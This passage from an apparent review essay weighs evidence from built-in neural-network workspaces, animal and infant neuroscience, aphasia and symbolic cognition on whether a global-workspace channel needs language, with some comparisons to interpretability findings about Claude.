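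The weak point in this evidence is how synergy was measured. Proca and colleagues used the minimum-mutual-information rule to calculate how much information pairs of neurons carry about the next layer or the next moment. Under this rule, neurons that carry unrelated information can count as synergistic. A network that handles two senses could therefore score higher by storing unrelated information in separate neurons instead of reusing the same ones.

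The researchers checked the logic and Animal-AI results with a second rule, but that rule has the same fault. The exclusive-or results are less vulnerable to it, because a network must combine its inputs to solve that task.

Synergy was also highest between the input and the first layer, whereas in language models it is highest in the middle layers. Proca and colleagues call this result preliminary because the layers differed in size. A network with two hidden layers also hardly has a middle to compare. Rosas co-wrote both this paper and the synergistic core study, so the two are not independent support for the link between synergy and flexible learning.

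### A transformer with a shared workspace

In an ordinary transformer, positions exchange information in pairs. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, replaced these exchanges with a few memory slots that all positions share. At each layer, the network does the following:

1. Each slot forms a query from its current contents, and each position offers a key and a value.
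2. The positions whose keys best match the queries write most to the slots. In a stricter version, only a fixed number of positions may write at all.
3. Every position reads the updated slots and adds the result to its own vector.
4. The slots keep their contents for the next layer, where those contents affect what enters next.

The write step is ordinary attention, with queries *Q* from the slots and keys *K* and values *V* from the positions, where *d* is the length of a key:

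new slot contents = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

A gate then mixes the new contents with the old. The design therefore builds in two things that nobody has established in Claude: competition for entry, and selection that depends on what the workspace already holds. It also requires less computation. In one task, which divides an image into 256 patches and uses eight slots, comparing every patch with every other takes 65,536 comparisons, while writing to the slots and reading from them takes 4,096.

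That task was to decide whether three clusters of dots form an equilateral triangle. The workspace version learned faster and reached higher accuracy than an ordinary transformer, both on this task and on questions about coloured shapes, such as which shape is closest to the red one. The network received each question as an 11-bit code, so it needed no knowledge of language.

Two further tests on the coloured shapes suggest that the shared channel itself was responsible. Replacing it with a second round of pairwise attention made performance much worse, and wiping the slots at every layer slowed learning.

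Elsewhere the gain was small. In a video task that involves tracking an object while others cover it, accuracy rose from 70.83% to 71.33%, with reported uncertainties of 0.44 and 0.34 points. A plain transformer did almost as well.

Goyal and colleagues also varied the workspace's capacity. They added slots to a modular network that predicts the paths of bouncing balls, and measured how well it kept the balls apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

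| Workspace | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None (pairwise exchange) | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

The network did worse with two slots than with no workspace, and only slightly better with ten. This supports the idea that a narrow channel can be useful because it is narrow, though the best width may differ for other tasks.

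Flexible reuse across tasks matters more for the general-intelligence explanation, and the closest test of it used Atari games. Goyal and colleagues trained a modular network with ten specialists on one game and then another, for 36 pairs of games. Adding a workspace raised the median score by 13% on one game and 11% on the other. They attribute the gains to better transfer to the new game and less damage to what the network had learned from the old one.

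### The Perceiver

Engineers have also arrived at a similar design while trying to save computation. The Perceiver, introduced in 2021, passes large inputs through a small set of internal vectors instead of comparing every part of the input with every other. Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022), in *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, argue that it meets global workspace theory's main requirements. It uses attention to read information from its modules, process it among the internal vectors, and write the result back to the modules.

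They tested it on tasks adapted from psychology, treating the four quarters of an image as separate visual modules. In the simplest task, the network names a digit as it appears. In another, it names the digit from two steps earlier. The hardest task starts with a symbol for "sum", "minimum" or "maximum". Plus signs then mark some of the quarters, digits appear in all four, and the network has to apply the operation to the digits in the marked quarters. They tested the network on new combinations of marked quarters.

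For comparison, Juliani and colleagues replaced the attention that reads and writes with fixed connections, removed the internal attention, or did both:

| Network | Digit in a new place | Digit with a distractor | Two steps back, with a distractor | Combining marked digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed connections, no internal attention | 6% | 75% | 51% | 3% |
| Fixed connections, internal attention | 8% | 83% | 32% | 2% |
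| Attention to modules, no internal attention | 98% | 91% | 32% | 56% |
| Full Perceiver | 93% | 74% | 72% | 56% |

Attention to the modules clearly matters when a digit moves to a quarter where it never appeared in training. Fixed connections learn about each quarter separately, while attention treats the modules as an unordered set.

The evidence for the complete design is weaker. Juliani and colleagues write that only the full Perceiver performed above chance on the hardest task, but they report the same 56% score for the version without internal attention. If those scores are right, internal attention added nothing on the one task meant to require every property of a workspace. The simpler version also did better at naming a digit beside a distractor, and all four networks could recall a digit from two steps earlier when there was no distractor.

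An ordinary transformer uses attention without a bottleneck, but none of the alternatives did. The experiment therefore can't show that the bottleneck, rather than attention in general, produced the gains.

### Joining two senses

Rufin VanRullen's group in Toulouse builds workspaces that connect networks trained separately on different kinds of input. In *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (2023), Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen train one network on images and another on descriptions, then freeze both. They then train encoders that map each network's representations into a shared space, and decoders that map them back.

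The system learns from matched pairs to represent an image and its description in the same way and to convert either into the other. When an image has no description, the system converts it into one and back, and training reduces the difference between the result and the original. This lets the system learn mostly from unmatched examples, and it needed between a quarter and a seventh as much matched data as a fully supervised system.

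Devillers and colleagues count a shared space as a workspace only if the system can also send its contents back to each sense. By this standard, a model such as CLIP has no workspace, because it places images and captions in a common space but has no decoders. They don't claim to have implemented the whole theory, since they used only two inputs and left out competition for entry. Their experiments paired vision with language, so the results support the value of a shared format but don't show that it is independent of words.

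Later work with agents replaced the descriptions with lists of numbers giving an object's properties, such as position, size and colour. In *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace*, Maytié, Devillers and colleagues (2024) trained agents that received one kind of input through a frozen workspace, then switched them to the other. The agents could still do the task without further training. Agents using a version that only aligned the two inputs, as CLIP does, didn't transfer like this, so training the system to broadcast seems to have made a difference.

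*Multimodal Dreaming* (Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen, 2025) combines a workspace with Dreamer, a method in which an agent learns partly from imagined episodes. The agent has to move a shape to the centre of a small image and turn it to point upwards. A separate network learns to predict how each action will change the contents of the workspace, and the agent practises on those predictions.

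The agent with the workspace performed well after about 20,000 steps, while standard Dreamer and a version that received separate compressed codes for the two inputs each needed about 200,000. Agents that learned without imagined episodes needed about 400,000 steps with separate codes and 200,000 with a workspace. Standard Dreamer eventually did slightly better than the workspace agent, though. The test used a single simple environment, and the researchers pretrained the workspace on random samples from it, which the step counts don't seem to include.

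When the researchers removed either the image or the list of numbers, performance held up mostly intact for the workspace agents and collapsed for all the others. The comparison favored the workspace agents, though. Their workspace had learned to reconstruct both inputs from either one alone, and the researchers manually gave the remaining input full weight. The other agents had trained only with both inputs. Training them with one input randomly missing would show how much of the advantage comes from the workspace.

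The same system also lacks ignition, the process by which one content is supposed to suppress its rivals in the brain's workspace. If the numbers describe a small red shape and the image shows one of a different size and colour, giving both inputs equal weight produces a shape of intermediate size and colour. Claude's middle layers, which nobody designed for this, come closer to ignition when a prompt blends two countries.

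The group later added a form of selection. Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, trained a small selector to set how much weight a frozen workspace gives each input when some are corrupted. The selector had far fewer trainable parameters than systems whose parts are all trained together, and what it learned carried over better to other tasks and even to a type of input absent from its training. On a standard film dataset, the full system roughly matched existing methods.

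### Chaining operations

A workspace should also let one module use another's result, including in sequences the system has never practised. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) tested this with addition in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*. They drew on work by Sackur and Dehaene, who found that people can perform single operations unconsciously but need conscious control to chain them.

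The network has an input module that sees a digit once, an incrementer that adds one, and an output module that gives the answer. At every step, a controller called the router sets three gates, *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃, which add up to one:

workspace = *g*₁ × input digit + *g*₂ × incremented digit + *g*₃ × output digit

The incrementer works on whatever the workspace held a step earlier. Suppose the router has trained only on adding numbers from 1 to 7, and now has to add 9 to 4. Digits wrap round after 9, so the right answer is 3. A correct run goes like this:

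1. The input gate opens, and the workspace holds 4.
2. The increment gate opens. The incrementer takes the 4 and returns 5.
3. The gate stays open for eight more steps, and the workspace goes through 6, 7, 8, 9, 0, 1, 2 and 3.
4. The output gate opens, and the network answers 3.

No correct run in training had more than seven increments, so the eighth and ninth are new. They still work because the incrementer's result is in the same code as the input digit, and the incrementer works the same way wherever its input comes from. But the shared code only makes the steps compatible, and the router still has to count to nine, which no correct run in training required.

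Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen compared this network with a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. The workspace network was significantly better at adding numbers left out of training in every condition except the one where training covered 1 to 7 and the test was to add 8.

The comparison also favours the workspace network because the researchers designed its incrementer by hand. It could add one from the start, while the other networks had to learn everything from examples. A second version learned both to read handwritten digits and to increment them, and it answered 90% of test problems correctly. But the researchers supplied the correct sequence of gates while the incrementer was learning, and they didn't use this version in the test with unfamiliar numbers.

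### Built in or emergent?

The built-in workspaces show that a system can benefit from a shared channel without using language, but not that a network would develop one on its own. Goyal and colleagues' slots broadcast their contents because the researchers connected them to every position. Training could favour such a structure because of its benefits, but ordinary training changes a network in small steps and may first reach a different solution that performs well.

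A larger gain from adding a workspace makes it less likely that the plain network had already developed one. If the ordinary transformer had formed its own shared channel while learning about coloured shapes, adding another should have made less difference. Where the gain was negligible, as in the tracking task, the plain network may have developed a channel or the task may not need one. A swap test could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could replace the plain transformer's internal representation of the red object with that of another object, then check whether the answers about its shape, position and nearest neighbour all changed.

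In the addition experiment, the internal states of the plain networks, a transformer and an LSTM, depended on which number they had to add but hardly changed from step to step. This suggests that they had memorised answers instead of counting. Training favoured memorising because there were at most 90 problems to learn and a correct answer was rewarded at every time step, so a network that answered at once would earn more reward than one that counted slowly. A language model encounters far more problems than it could memorise, which may be why reusable intermediate results appear in Claude and not in these networks.

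Plain networks develop reusable parts when they have to learn many small tasks. Proca and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2019), where such networks formed groups of units specialised for components of the tasks, and Johnston and Fusi (2021), where they formed abstract representations. Neither finding requires the parts to communicate through a narrow shared channel.

At a much larger scale, Huang and Wang found similar patterns of selection and reuse in several families of vision-language models. These models had no built-in workspace and differed in internal organisation, but all of them had learned from text.

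The evidence lacks a test of a large network trained on many tasks without text or a built-in workspace. Proca and colleagues' last experiment could be adapted for this. Two copies of the network would learn the same nonverbal tasks for the same number of steps, one copy in sequence and the other with the tasks mixed. Researchers would then swap internal contents instead of measuring synergy. If flexible reuse creates a workspace, a single swap should change the answers to several tasks mainly in the mixed-task copy, which had to keep all its abilities at once. If architecture and the training objective are enough, both copies should respond similarly on the tasks they can still do.

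## Animals, infants and people without language

There is still no artificial network that learns many tasks and has never processed text, but the brain of a crow or a monkey comes close to such a system. Most experiments on these brains test for ignition. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one thought for another in Claude, but Dehaene and Naccache write that doing this in a brain "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

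### Reports without speech

An animal can learn to move its eyes or head to report what it saw. Researchers usually show it stimuli so faint that it detects them only some of the time. The stimulus is the same whether or not the animal detects it, so any difference in brain activity must come from the brain itself.

A trained response doesn't necessarily show access, because the brain also uses information that can't be reported. In blindsight, people with damage to V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, can sometimes point to objects that they say they can't see. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) found a similar split in two macaques with damage to V1 on one side. The monkeys were better at choosing where a stimulus had appeared than at indicating whether one had appeared at all. Faint stimuli in the unaffected half of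 the visual field produced no such gap, so poor visibility alone doesn't explain it. Reporting whether a stimulus appeared therefore seems to require something more than a forced guess about its location, even in an animal that can't speak.

Another method puts a learned response in conflict with a reflex. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, describes an experiment by Ben-Haim and colleagues in which a square flashed on one side of a screen just before a target appeared on the other. When the square stayed on for 400 milliseconds, macaques used it to predict where the target would appear. When it lasted 17 milliseconds, it drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. People responded the same way, and said they were aware of the square only when they could use it to predict the target.

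### A faint circle in a monkey's brain

*The threshold for conscious report* (van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues, 2018) provides the most detailed evidence for ignition in animals. The researchers trained monkeys to detect a faint circle that appeared for 50 milliseconds on half of the trials. After a delay of 450 milliseconds, the monkeys looked at where the circle had been if they had seen it, or at a grey dot if they had not. On trials without a circle, they wrongly reported one about 5–10% of the time. The researchers recorded neurons in V1, in the later visual area V4, and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain.

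They then calculated how much activity a missed circle evoked, as a percentage of the activity when the monkey detected a circle of the same contrast. For the hardest circles, the figure was 46% in V1 but only 14% in V4, so much of the signal disappeared within the visual cortex. For the easiest, it was 83% in V4 and 22% in the prefrontal cortex, so those signals got through the visual areas and faded afterwards.

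Strong activity in the visual cortex wasn't enough for a monkey to report a circle. An easy circle that a monkey missed evoked at least as much activity in V1 and V4 as a hard one it detected. In the prefrontal cortex, however, detected circles evoked more activity than missed ones at every level of contrast, and activity also rose when a monkey reported a circle that wasn't there.

Dehaene, a co-author, built a simple model that reproduces these results. It has five areas in a chain, with strong connections in both directions between the parietal and frontal areas. If activity in these two areas exceeds a threshold, they keep each other active. Otherwise, the activity dies away. Random fluctuations sometimes cross the threshold without any stimulus, causing a false alarm.

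However, the recorded prefrontal neurons help plan eye movements, and the monkeys knew throughout the delay where to look if they had seen the circle. Some of the sustained activity could therefore be preparation for that eye movement. Van Vugt and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate experience from report, but they point out that prefrontal neurons also track what a monkey sees in experiments that require no report.

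In experiments without reports, a monkey with nothing to report may still think about what it sees. Cohen et al. (2024) call this difficulty, known as the "bored monkey problem", an inherent limitation of the approach. It matters less for studying access than for studying experience, because thinking about a stimulus is one of the things a workspace is supposed to make possible.

The location of the threshold may also vary between species. *The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex* combines recordings from two detection experiments in mice with a small network model. In the model, the late, report-related activity in V1 required the prefrontal cortex, but the parietal cortex ultimately determined whether that activity occurred.

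### Crows and the problem of planning a movement

*A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert, 2020) describes a task that separates seeing from preparing to move. A crow saw a faint stimulus or a blank screen, waited, and then saw a coloured cue. If the cue was red, the crow had to move its head if it had seen the stimulus and hold still if it hadn't. A blue cue reversed the rule. During the delay, the crow could know whether it had seen the stimulus but not which response would be correct.

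The team recorded 480 neurons in two crows' nidopallium caudolaterale, an area whose role in birds resembles that of the prefrontal cortex in mammals. While the stimulus was on the screen, the neurons' activity mostly reflected its intensity. During the delay, many neurons instead reflected what the crow would report, even when it was about to report a stimulus that hadn't appeared. Wagener and Nieder later found separate groups of neurons for "present" and "absent". The "absent" group makes it harder to explain the delay activity as a fading trace of the stimulus.

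Birds and mammals split about 320 million years ago, and the crow's nidopallium has none of the layers found in mammalian cortex. If both have a workspace, it may well have evolved twice, which would favour an explanation based on the demands of flexible behaviour. But *Consciousness without cortex* (Nieder, 2021) also describes similarities in wiring. Both kinds of brain have feedback loops, specialised modules and highly connected hubs, so this shared architecture could still explain the workspace.

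Nobody has shown that the crow's brain broadcasts the content. Nieder says that showing this would require recording from many areas at once. A review by Gianmarco Maldarelli and Onur Güntürkün, summarised in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, concludes that the bird data fit global workspace theory and two of its rivals equally well.

Gutfreund objects more broadly that the crows made a perceptual decision, and that a decision can occur without felt experience. Part of his argument also applies to access. Any system that makes a yes-or-no choice from uncertain evidence needs an internal state that predicts the choice, but that state could be used by one process or many. The Sokoban network, for example, chooses between moves with no known global channel.

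The crow experiment with coloured cues partly answers this, because the crow has to be able to apply either rule to the same remembered percept, which can therefore lead to opposite movements. This is a modest form of flexible reuse. In a stronger experiment, a crow would use one remembered picture to choose a matching object, a place to search and a tool. Researchers would then alter the neural activity that represents the picture and check whether all three choices changed.

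### Infants before they can talk

In 2013 Sid Kouider and colleagues tested 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months. They flashed faces among scrambled images and varied how visible the faces were. Adults show a late brain response about 300 milliseconds after a brief picture if it is visible enough for them to report seeing it. The infants' late response had a similar visibility threshold but was slower, beginning after about 900 milliseconds in the youngest group, where it was also weak, and after about 750 in the older groups.

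In the Science News article *Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies' brains*, neuroscientist Charles Nelson said that similar brain activity doesn't necessarily reflect the same mental operation in infants and adults, especially because these responses change so much in early childhood. Teodora Gliga added that nobody had confirmed, even in adults, that the sequence of responses marks a transition to conscious perception. She still thought the method was useful for studying when infants respond to their surroundings and learn from them.

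*Infant Consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira, 2026) describes more recent experiments on other signatures. Newborns and three-month-olds heard sequences of tones that followed a larger pattern. When a sequence broke that pattern, the infants' brains produced a response resembling a late wave in adults. At three to five months, infants also show an attentional blink, in which the brain responds fully to the first of two target pictures shown close together in a rapid stream, but not to the second.

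The attentional blink is the more relevant result for a workspace, since it suggests that two contents compete for limited capacity. But the evidence again relies partly on a late brain wave, and researchers disagree about what that wave means in adults. Passos-Ferreira also notes that infants younger than about six or seven months do not show some of the masking effects typical of adult vision. Some theorists take this as a sign that the necessary feedback loops are still immature.

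These infants had heard speech for months, so they weren't free of language in the way a monkey is, but they could not yet talk, and the newborns can't have learned to think in words. If the signatures do reflect ignition, then ignition doesn't require the ability to put contents into words. The signatures are much weaker evidence about general intelligence, because a newborn solves few problems of any kind.

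### Synergy in human and macaque brains

The idea of a synergistic core comes from *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, a study of brain scans by Andrea Luppi, Pedro Mediano and colleagues. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues write that the synergistic regions in that study include the default mode and executive control networks, which are especially expanded in humans compared with other primates.

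Human brains show greater synergy than macaque brains. The general-intelligence explanation predicts this if people solve a wider range of problems than macaques, and the language explanation predicts it because people acquired language. Human brains are also larger and have more association cortex. Comparing two species that differ in all these ways can't show which difference explains the greater synergy.

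Comparisons among people would be more useful. Researchers could follow infants through their first two years and see whether synergy rises with vocabulary or with success on nonverbal problems. They could also compare deaf adults who learned sign language from birth with others who learned it late, matching the groups for nonverbal ability. A difference in synergy would then suggest that language contributes to it, though late learners may also have missed other social experience.

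Macaques and marmosets have no language, but their brains show some synergy. *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* reports recordings from five awake marmosets as they heard unexpected sounds. Signals about the surprise were synergistic both between auditory and frontal areas and within the auditory cortex. In a simulated brain, synergy between the two areas appeared only when strong long-distance connections ran in both directions.

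Synergy in the marmosets therefore wasn't confined to the highest areas, and in the simulation it depended on wiring. But the marmoset study measured information about unexpected sounds, while Luppi's group measured information about the regions' own future, so their maps of synergy needn't match. As in language models, the synergy score could also be higher because the parts are more specialised, even if they are no more integrated.

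### Could language be the shared channel?

Some philosophers and psychologists think that language integrates human thought. In *The Cognitive Functions of Language* (2002), the philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed that the mind has specialised systems for domains such as space, objects and other people. Each system produces its own kind of thought, and a sentence can combine these thoughts. For example, "The toy is to the left of the blue wall" combines a spatial relation with a colour. On this view, inner speech does much of what Baars assigned to the global workspace.

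Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson had tested a similar idea in 1999. They hid an object in a corner of a rectangular room, turned an adult around until they were disoriented, and asked them to find the object. In a room with four white walls, diagonally opposite corners look the same because both have, for example, a long wall to the left of a short one. If one wall is blue, the two corners look different.

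Earlier studies had found that rats and young children often ignored a coloured wall and searched both corners equally. Adults normally used the wall, but when they had to repeat a recorded passage aloud as they heard it, they too searched both corners about equally. Clapping along to a rhythm didn't have this effect. The researchers concluded that adults need language to combine the shape of the room with the colour of the wall.

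In 2008 Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe found that this result depends on the conditions. Adults given explicit instructions about the task could use the coloured wall while repeating speech. A nonverbal spatial task interfered at least as much as the verbal one, and in a larger room neither task interfered. Other researchers have found that fish and monkeys can combine the two cues. Language may help people notice or remember the useful cue, but it is evidently not the only way to combine the two.

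Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that learning a language gives a learner thousands of abstractions that earlier generations worked out, in a form compact enough to learn and recombine. Almost anyone can learn number words, for instance, though few people could invent them. Deaf people who live in a numerate society without learning a conventional language struggle to represent exact quantities. Lupyan and colleagues don't claim that people think in sentences.

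They cite several other kinds of evidence. Deaf children without access to a conventional sign language have difficulty with some spatial tasks and with understanding other people's beliefs. Adults learn categories more easily when the categories have names, even when their nonverbal experience is the same. Interfering with language makes it harder to learn rules or to attend to a single property, such as colour.

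The experiments on adults support a causal role for language more directly than the comparisons with deaf children do, because a child without a shared language also misses conversations, explanations and much ordinary teaching. Lupyan and colleagues observe that people learn what others think largely by being told. Missing those conversations would explain a delay in understanding beliefs without implying that language creates a general-purpose channel.

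They apply the same reasoning to machines. They say the most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, using nonverbal versions of the same tasks. They expect the nonverbal networks to match many abilities of animals but to do poorly at analogies, complex social reasoning and skills unrelated to survival. Even if they are right, a network without language could still have a workspace, with less useful content to put in it.

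### Thinking after the loss of language

People with severe aphasia have lost much of their ability to speak or understand language, usually after a stroke. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three such men who could no longer tell from a sentence who had done what to whom. The men could still handle structure in arithmetic, solving sums in which the order of the numbers or the position of brackets mattered.

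Lupyan and colleagues, however, cite evidence that people with aphasia do worse on average on some nonverbal reasoning tests and have trouble recognising that a cherry and a brick are alike in colour. But a stroke rarely damages only the language areas, so a low average could come from injury to neighbouring tissue. One person who reasons well despite losing most of their language therefore counts more strongly against the idea that reasoning requires language than a low group average counts for it. Still, a few preserved words could help that person, and the evidence covers only the abilities that researchers tested.

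Brain imaging also supports a separation between thought and language. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued that people don't need language to think. Fedorenko's group has identified a network of brain areas that responds to spoken and written sentences. Working with numbers, interpreting actions and inferring what others believe do not activate it. If those tasks use a workspace, not everything in it has to pass through the language areas.

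Lupyan and colleagues reply that separate brain areas don't imply separate origins. As people become fluent, grammar and pronunciation may become specialised skills, while concepts first learned through language spread to other areas. They make the same point about language models, which learn from text both to match verbs to nouns and to diagnose disease, but can develop different mechanisms for each.

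Their reply also limits what aphasia can show, because the men who solved sums had used language for decades before losing it. Their success is good evidence against Carruthers's view if that view means that people need sentences each time they combine different kinds of information, but it is weak evidence against the idea that people need language to acquire some of the concepts they combine.

### An older workspace with new symbols

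Dehaene takes a middle position, that symbols enriched a workspace already present in other animals. In *Symbols and mental programs*, Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues (2022) argue that people have several internal "languages" for things like mathematics, music and shapes. These resemble programming languages more than English, because they combine a few basic instructions into longer ones.

For example, the sequence AABBAABB has eight items, but a short program can describe it:

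repeat twice [repeat A twice, repeat B twice]

A person who finds a pattern in a sequence can remember the pattern instead of each separate item. The researchers tested this by showing people sequences of eight positions around an octagon, which is more than people can usually hold in mind. With irregular sequences, people made errors more than half the time. They did much better when the positions formed a zigzag, a square or another regular pattern, and could often predict the rest after seeing only three to five positions.

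People found a sequence easier when describing it took a shorter program. This was also true of preschool children and of Mundurucu speakers in the Amazon with little or no schooling. Activity in parietal and prefrontal areas outside the classical language network tracked the length of the program until a sequence became too complex to compress. In related work on shapes, humans found regular figures easier to process, but other primates did not.

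Van Kerkoerle et al. (2023) found another possible difference between humans and monkeys. People who learn that a picture predicts a sound may also expect the picture when they hear the sound, just as they link an object and its name in both directions. Monkeys' brains showed surprise responses only for the direction they had learned, and mostly in sensory areas. The researchers suggest that humans evolved a brain network for symbols that work in both directions.

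This evidence supports a distinction between having a workspace and having symbols to put in it. Monkeys could have a workspace with few or no symbols. Claude's word-like contents could then resemble human thought because both use symbols, even if animals acquired a workspace for other reasons. But the evidence doesn't show that symbolic thought arose independently of ordinary language. The Mundurucu participants and the preschool children all spoke a language, and Lupyan's reply about separate brain areas applies here too.

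Language models can't have followed the same path, however. Evolution could add symbols to an existing animal brain. A language model starts with random connections and receives discrete tokens from its first training step, so any shared channel and symbolic format may develop together. Dehaene's account could therefore be right about human evolution even if the structure in Claude comes from language.

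### Differences between brains and networks

The evidence from animals makes it unlikely that ignition requires language. But an artificial network still might not develop a workspace without language, because brains start with many advantages. One is the loop between parietal and frontal areas that produces ignition in van Vugt and colleagues' model. Without such a loop, a transformer trained on the same detection task might report accurately by a quite different mechanism.

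Brains also inherit part of their organisation. Passos-Ferreira reports that infants are born with immature versions of large brain networks linked to consciousness in adults, whereas a language model's synergistic core appears only with training. Evolution may have built long-distance connections into animal brains, but a vision or chess network has to form any equivalent during training.

Controlling a body adds another pressure, because an animal has to choose between competing plans and use the same information to guide its eyes, limbs and later memory. A monkey can look in only one direction at a time, and a crow can't both approach an object and fly away from it. An artificial agent that controls a body across many tasks would face similar demands. Researchers could train such an agent without text, with and without recurrent connections, to see which of these differences matters.
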